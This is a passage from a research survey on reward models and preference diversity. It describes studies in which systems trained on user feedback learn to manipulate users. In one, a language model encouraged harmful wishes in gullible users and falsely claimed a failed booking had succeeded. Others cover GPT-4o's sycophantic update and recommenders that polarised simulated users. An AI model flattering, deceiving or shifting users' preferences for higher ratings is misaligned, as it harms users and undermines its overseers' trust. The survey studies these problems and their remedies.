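Personal training added only about 1.5 points out of 100 to what pooled training achieved. This counts against the view that pooling fails most users, and Kirk and colleagues take it as a sign that people's preferences have a lot in common. They also suggest that if participants returned to the subjects they had discussed two years earlier, the pooled model could already have learned what people who ask about those subjects tend to like. The average gain could also be small even if a few people with unusual tastes gained a lot. Most participants had supplied only a handful of conversations, which gave personal training little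 data.

### Do reward models predict some people worse?

A pooled reward model can't match everyone's preferences when people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested models whose scores also gave little indication of whether annotators disagreed about a pair of responses. For one model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict scores from 1 to 5, the higher-scoring response led by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when annotators had strong preferences on both sides.

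It is harder to show that the errors repeatedly affect the same people. Elle compared reward models with demographic groups on controversial opinions, not everyday requests. In the film test of P-GRPO, the gaps between groups reflect how predictable people's viewing was, not how much they enjoyed the films.

Newer benchmarks test a wider range of preferences, but they don't collect those preferences from real people. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 requests, varying features such as formality, length and technical level. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that this response would suit best. One response on the meaning of "armed robbery" was short and formal, for someone who wanted a precise legal definition, while another was long and casual, for a workshop with teenagers. A reward model passes if it gives the highest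 score to the response that the prompt was written for.

The best of 24 reward models chose the correct response from a pair 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest accuracy at picking the correct response out of four was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model most accurate on pairs ranked all four responses in the same order across three phrasings of a request only 58% of the time. The prompts described what the user wanted, so a lack of information about the user can't explain these errors. Even users who state their preferences may therefore receive inaccurate rewards.

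Zhou and Li break down their main results by subject, not by type of preference. The most accurate model on pairs scored 73% on chat and 66% on reasoning, but these figures don't show whether it was much better at recognising a good short answer than a good technical one. No user confirmed that the intended response was the one they would have chosen.

*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) reports accuracy separately for satisfied and dissatisfied people. The study used 1,300 conversations between people seeking emotional support and human supporters. The help-seekers rated the supporters' messages from 1 to 5 during the conversation. The researchers trained a language model to predict whether each rating would be high (4 or 5) or low. Its weighted F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was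 0.84 for the majority of users and 0.28 for the minority.

This gap follows almost entirely from how the researchers defined the groups, so it is not strong evidence that the model fails people with unusual preferences. They put users in the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were high, and everyone else in the minority, which made up 18.6% of conversations. Over 90% of the majority's ratings were high, compared with roughly 40% of the minority's. A rule that always predicted a high rating would therefore score about 0.9 for the majority and 0.2 for the minority, an even larger gap.

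Fu and colleagues then sorted users into two clusters and trained a separate model for each, which raised the minority's score from 0.28 to 0.61 and the majority's from 0.84 to 0.89. So a model can learn to predict low ratings for people who often give them. The researchers reported the training round that scored best on the evaluation data, so these figures are probably too high.

In PRISM-X, simulated users were poor at identifying which model a particular person preferred. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details and self-description. When GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations, it identified their favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 69% agreement between people's own ratings and rankings. When it held its own conversations, it was right 32% of the time, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. It also favoured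 whichever model came first, ranking that one best in 45% of cases and the last one best in 7%. The simulated users still put the four models in the right order overall. This supports using them to compare the average quality of training methods, but not to find out who is badly served.

### Satisfaction with the best available answer

None of these studies measures how satisfied different people are with the best answer a language model could give them. To measure this, researchers would have to show each person a wide range of answers, including some tailored to that person, and put everyone's ratings on a common scale.

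PRISM has part of the data needed to measure how much users differ in how easily they are satisfied, since each participant rated several responses to the same prompt. But the models were told to answer in 50 words or fewer, so nobody who wanted a full derivation could have received one. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are.

The analysis of PRISM-X deals with this problem by giving each participant a separate baseline. This is sensible for comparing models, but the baseline absorbs differences in both how satisfied people are and how strictly they rate. Participants also said how much they would pay for a week's use of each model, up to $10, and on average they offered 43 cents more for the personally trained model than for the standard one. Unlike slider positions, dollars are a common unit, but these payments were hypothetical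 and a dollar is worth more to some people than to others.

There is better evidence that language models rarely offer the answers some people would choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four responses, most of which the researchers had selected to express different values. These values varied along two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely around the middle of both scales. Almost all English responses from 21 language models fell at the secular and self-expressive ends, in a region that included only 41% of people.

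The 41% doesn't measure how many people are satisfied, since someone who would choose a traditional answer may still be happy with a secular one. The spread among people is also partly due to chance. If the requests were divided evenly between the two scales, each person's position on a scale rests on about seven choices. Someone who chose at random among traditional, balanced and secular responses would often land 0.15 or more from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. But chance can't explain why the models cluster at one end while people centre on the middle.

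The models could give the missing answers when asked. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked for four responses that represented diverse values. Models trained on these more varied responses could also learn to favour traditional values, while models trained on the usual samples did not. People who want such answers may therefore have a low reward level without having a low ceiling. The system can produce the answers they prefer, but ordinary feedback collection rarely lets them choose one. The researchers used the more varied sampling to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people, typically with many more comparisons from each person than in PRISM.

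Low satisfaction is hard to interpret even with direct ratings, as the emotional-support conversations show. Fu and colleagues report that the minority responded especially well to emotional strategies, such as reassurance, compared with practical ones, such as suggestions. High ratings rose from 33% to 44% in the minority, but only from 91% to 94% in the majority, which had little room to improve. The odds of a high rating rose by about 60% in the minority and 55% in the majority, so both groups preferred the emotional strategies by almost the same margin. The main difference was that the minority gave lower ratings to everything. This pattern could come from strict raters, people whose troubles no conversation could ease, or people paired with poor supporters.

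## Whether systems move users toward preferences that are easy to satisfy

All five views assume that the way a system treats people doesn't change what they want. A system that can change what people want can also raise its rewards by replacing preferences that are hard to satisfy with easier ones. A gap in reward level doesn't affect a plain average over a fixed population, but such a system can gain from the gap by changing people's preferences.

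The hard user from the earlier example gives the technical answer a reward of 0.40 and the short answer 0.10. Suppose three short answers in a row change this user's tastes to match the easy user's, so that every later short answer earns 0.90.

| Rounds counted | Total from technical answers | Total from short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.40** | 0.10 |
| 4 | **1.60** | 1.20 |
| 5 | 2.00 | **2.10** |
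| 10 | 4.00 | **6.60** |

A system trained on the reward for one round gives the technical answer. A system trained on the total for ten rounds gives short answers, because the high rewards in the last seven rounds outweigh the low rewards in the first three. By the user's original tastes, the ten short answers are worth only 1.00 in total. Many systems discount later rewards instead of stopping at a fixed round. If each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, shifting the user's preferences yields more total reward when $\gamma^3$ exceeds 0.375, or $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.72.

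A change of taste can also be good for someone. A music teacher plays pupils pieces they don't yet enjoy, and many are grateful later. But the totals in the table would be the same whether the user had learned to appreciate short answers or had given up hoping for better ones.

### The first simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, warned that a system trained on human feedback could improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. They built a toy news service in which seeing an article always increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Some change was certain, so the experiment tested whether the training method would increase it. Population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the least successful of several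 learners with copies of the most successful, predicted clicks more accurately than ordinary training. It also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60%.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes makes different recommendations than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences.

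They simulated five users who each received 30 political articles. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, which could raise their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to 75%. The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning which way they leaned. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which got few clicks, and afterwards it got more clicks because they had become more partisan. It exploited polarisation in every user except the centrist.

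The simulated users' preferences did change, but only because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation. They based it on studies of social media and simplified it greatly. The result is evidence that training can find such an effect where it exists, but not that the effect is this strong in people.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues wanted developers to estimate these shifts before releasing a recommender. Besides the supply of content and the strength of tastes, their simulation includes another reason why some preferences earn more engagement, which is that some users choose more predictably. If a user with preferences $u$ sees a list of items $s$, the chance of choosing item $x$ is

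$$P(x\mid s,u)\propto P(s=x)\,e^{\beta_c\,x^\top u}$$

where $P(s=x)$ is the item's share of the list and $\beta_c$ measures how consistently the user chooses. Preferences are directions on a circle. The researchers made $\beta_c$ peak at two of them, with a value of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, and started the users near 130°. After each round, users moved towards preferences that they expected future lists to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current tastes. The rule comes from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

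To predict what a new recommender would do to users, Carroll and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They collect records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose.
2. They train a neural network to infer each user's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences, so the training checks whether the inferred ones predict the user's next choice through the formula above.
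3. They run the new recommender on simulated users. In each round the network predicts the user's preferences and choice, which become part of the history for the next round.
4. They compare the predicted preferences with two "safe" alternatives. One is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, and the other is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, which they call natural shifts.

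The comparison also gives a training objective. Let $r_t(u)=u^\top x_t$ be the value of the item chosen in round $t$ to someone with preferences $u$. The penalised recommender maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\Big]$$

with equal weight on all three terms. Items that a user likes only because the recommender has changed the user's tastes score badly on the last two. The table shows the average total per user, when the researchers trained and evaluated each recommender with the true rules of user behaviour.

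| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its items had no value under users' initial preferences. It shifted most users' preferences into one small range. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far.

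The penalty lowered the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as slight but most companies would probably not. The penalised recommender's higher scores on the other two measures are less informative than they seem, because it was trained partly to maximise those measures.

The network predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. However, its predictions made the unpenalised long-run recommender look safer than it was. Judged by users' initial preferences, the recommender's estimated value was 1.28 instead of −0.08. This estimate was still lower than the one for the penalised version.

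Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that long-run training would lead the system to act on its incentive to shift users' preferences, and they acknowledge that this won't happen in every real setting. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

Four years later, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, tested another remedy, again on simulated users. One module of their recommender is rewarded when users accept recommendations. The other is rewarded when users stay away and penalised when sessions run long. With a recommender that only maximised engagement, most users who found the content addictive fell into overuse, while those who didn't gradually left. The two-module version reduced overuse, but many users stopped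 using the platform. Letting both modules learn from every interaction made moderate use more stable. The paper gives no figures for these results. Its simulated users acquired habits that conflicted with their long-term interests, which is different from acquiring preferences that are easier to satisfy.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

A system can also earn high ratings without changing anyone's preferences if some users already reward bad answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each round used rated responses from new conversations with the latest version of the model.

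In one task the model talked to users who were tempted by things like drugs, theft or violence. The researchers set as few as 2% of these users to reward the model for encouraging them, and the rest to reward sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% while still giving the others appropriate advice. It identified the 2% by cues in their background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

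Such a small minority can have this effect because, if the policy can recognise a user type, the response that maximises that type's reward is the same whether the type makes up 2% of users or 50%. Changing the welfare rule wouldn't help, because these users rate the harmful response highest, so it would also count as good service under maximin and rankings. They are an extreme case of the misread user, whose satisfaction falls as the recorded reward rises. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate model.

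They tested four tasks in all, which differ in how far the model changes the user:

| Task | What training rewarded | Effect on the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Encouraging harmful wishes | No change in preferences, since the user already wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | Agreeing with any view, however extreme | No change in preferences, since the user already wanted agreement |
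| Booking a ticket | Claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, or talking the user out of it | A false belief or an abandoned plan |
| Advice on a risky action | Leaving out the drawbacks | The user takes the action, enjoys it and gives higher ratings afterwards |

Only the advice task resembles moving users into a state where they are easier to please. In that task, the researchers specified that the harmful action would lead to a good experience, a setup they call unrealistic. The other tasks show that some users are easier to please by bad means.

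The harm was hard to detect and prevent. When 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying about the booking to subtler attempts to talk users out of it.

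OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI still released the update after users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users.

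OpenAI's account is evidence that ratings from real people can reward behaviour that the developer considers harmful. It isn't evidence that users' preferences changed, because many people enjoyed flattery long before April 2025. It also doesn't establish that the model singled out a vulnerable minority.

### When badly served users leave

Driving away the users who are hardest to satisfy also makes the remaining users easier to satisfy on average, even if nobody's tastes change. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with a simple equation. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users, a share $\nu_k$ of them stay for the next round, and $b_k$ new ones arrive, then

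$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\nu_k\,\lambda_k^{(t)}+b_k$$

The share who stay depends on how well the system serves the group.

To apply this to the easy and the hard user, suppose that 100 new users of each type arrive every round, and that the share of each type who stay equals that type's average reward. The system starts with 100 of each and chooses the answer with the highest total reward, which is at first the mixed one. That answer keeps 80% of the easy users and 25% of the hard ones each round. After two rounds there are 244 easy users and 131 hard ones, and the short answer now has the highest total. Switching to it raises retention to 90% for easy users and cuts it to 10% for hard ones. In the long run there are 1,000 easy users and 111 hard ones.

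The average reward per user rises from 0.53 to 0.82, so the service appears to be improving while it serves hard users worse. The gap in reward level now determines which users stay and are counted in the average. The system does no long-run planning, because it only maximises the current total. A system trained on total long-run reward might even learn to keep the hard users, since users who leave contribute nothing.

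Hashimoto and colleagues show that a gap can also develop between groups that start out equal. In one example, the system must choose one number for two groups, one of which wants −1 and the other 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the chosen number and the one they want, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays for the next round. Choosing 0 treats both groups equally, but this balance is unstable because, under their equations, a small difference in group size grows by about 10% each round (a factor of $3/e$). Eventually the system chooses almost exactly what the larger group wants, and only about 2% of the smaller group's users stay each round.

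Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It minimises a version of the loss in which only bad outcomes count:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{loss}-\eta,\,0)^2\big]$$

The robust method ignores losses below the threshold $\eta$, and squaring gives the largest losses extra weight. In a simulated classification task with two initially equal groups, ordinary training usually began to perform poorly on one group after about 300 rounds, while the robust method kept its accuracy at about 80%.

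The researchers also tested text-completion systems with feedback from 1,000 crowd workers. Each worker retyped ten tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who said they would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The answers came from real people, but nobody observed whether they stopped using the system. The researchers assigned the dialects and used the survey responses to simulate changes in the user population.

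As with maximin, the method can also give too much weight to users who can't be satisfied very well, so they could keep a large influence on training without benefiting much. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that noisy data or malicious users can look like a badly served minority.

### Do short horizons, penalties or rescaling remove the incentive?

In the ten-round example, training for immediate reward removes the system's reason to give up reward now to shift the user's preferences. But such training does not always make a system short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. With population-based training they often cooperated, because selecting the most successful learners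 favoured those that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. A Q-learning system that gave no weight to future rewards also kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate in the same rounds in which it received the point for having cooperated before.

Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited a different learner. The method didn't work well in their news service. They also point out that a system with no incentive to change preferences may still change them by accident, as Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender did.

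Short horizons don't stop a system from learning to give bad answers that users already reward. Williams and colleagues' model learned to encourage harmful wishes when it was trained on ratings of single replies. Horizons of up to ten steps didn't significantly increase the harm, but training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence about better long-run methods. A system trained only on immediate approval also can't learn from users' later regret. OpenAI first said, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that in the GPT-4o update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

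A large enough penalty on shifts allows long-run training. In the ten-round example, suppose the system also counts each answer's value under the user's initial tastes, with equal weight. Technical answers then total 8.0 and short ones 7.6, so shifting the user's tastes no longer raises the total. Beyond twelve rounds it does again, because each later short answer adds 1.0 and each technical answer adds 0.8. The weight on initial tastes has to exceed 1.67 for the shift to lower the total however many rounds there are. Carroll and colleagues' two penalties together would be enough here if the user's tastes wouldn't have changed naturally, but a larger gap in reward level could outweigh them.

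Penalties also need a standard for acceptable change. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a related proposal, which rewards a recommender according to a model of the user's original interests. If the user independently becomes interested in politics, this system would keep recommending little of it. Random recommendations don't tie people to their original interests, but few people would choose them as a guide to how their tastes should develop. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define alignment when preferences can change, and concludes that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

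Rescaling rewards by group seems promising because it removes the difference in reward level between groups that lets the system earn more reward by shifting users' preferences. After rescaling across the three answers, the hard user's rewards for the technical and short answers become 1.22 and −1.22, while the easy user's reward for the short answer becomes 1.02. If the system relabels the user as soon as their tastes change, ten technical answers earn a total of 12.2, while ten short ones earn only 3.5.

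If the label stays the same, however, rescaling applies the same two constants to every reward the user gives, before and after the shift, so the short answers still score higher. P-GRPO keeps its labels fixed, but it trains on single responses, so its training doesn't reward planning a shift over several rounds.

Updating the labels can also create an incentive in the opposite direction. A hard user's favourite answer now earns 1.22 per round, while an easy user's earns only 1.02. If three technical answers could give an easy user the hard user's tastes, a system trained on the rescaled total would get a higher total by making that change over any horizon of 38 rounds or more.
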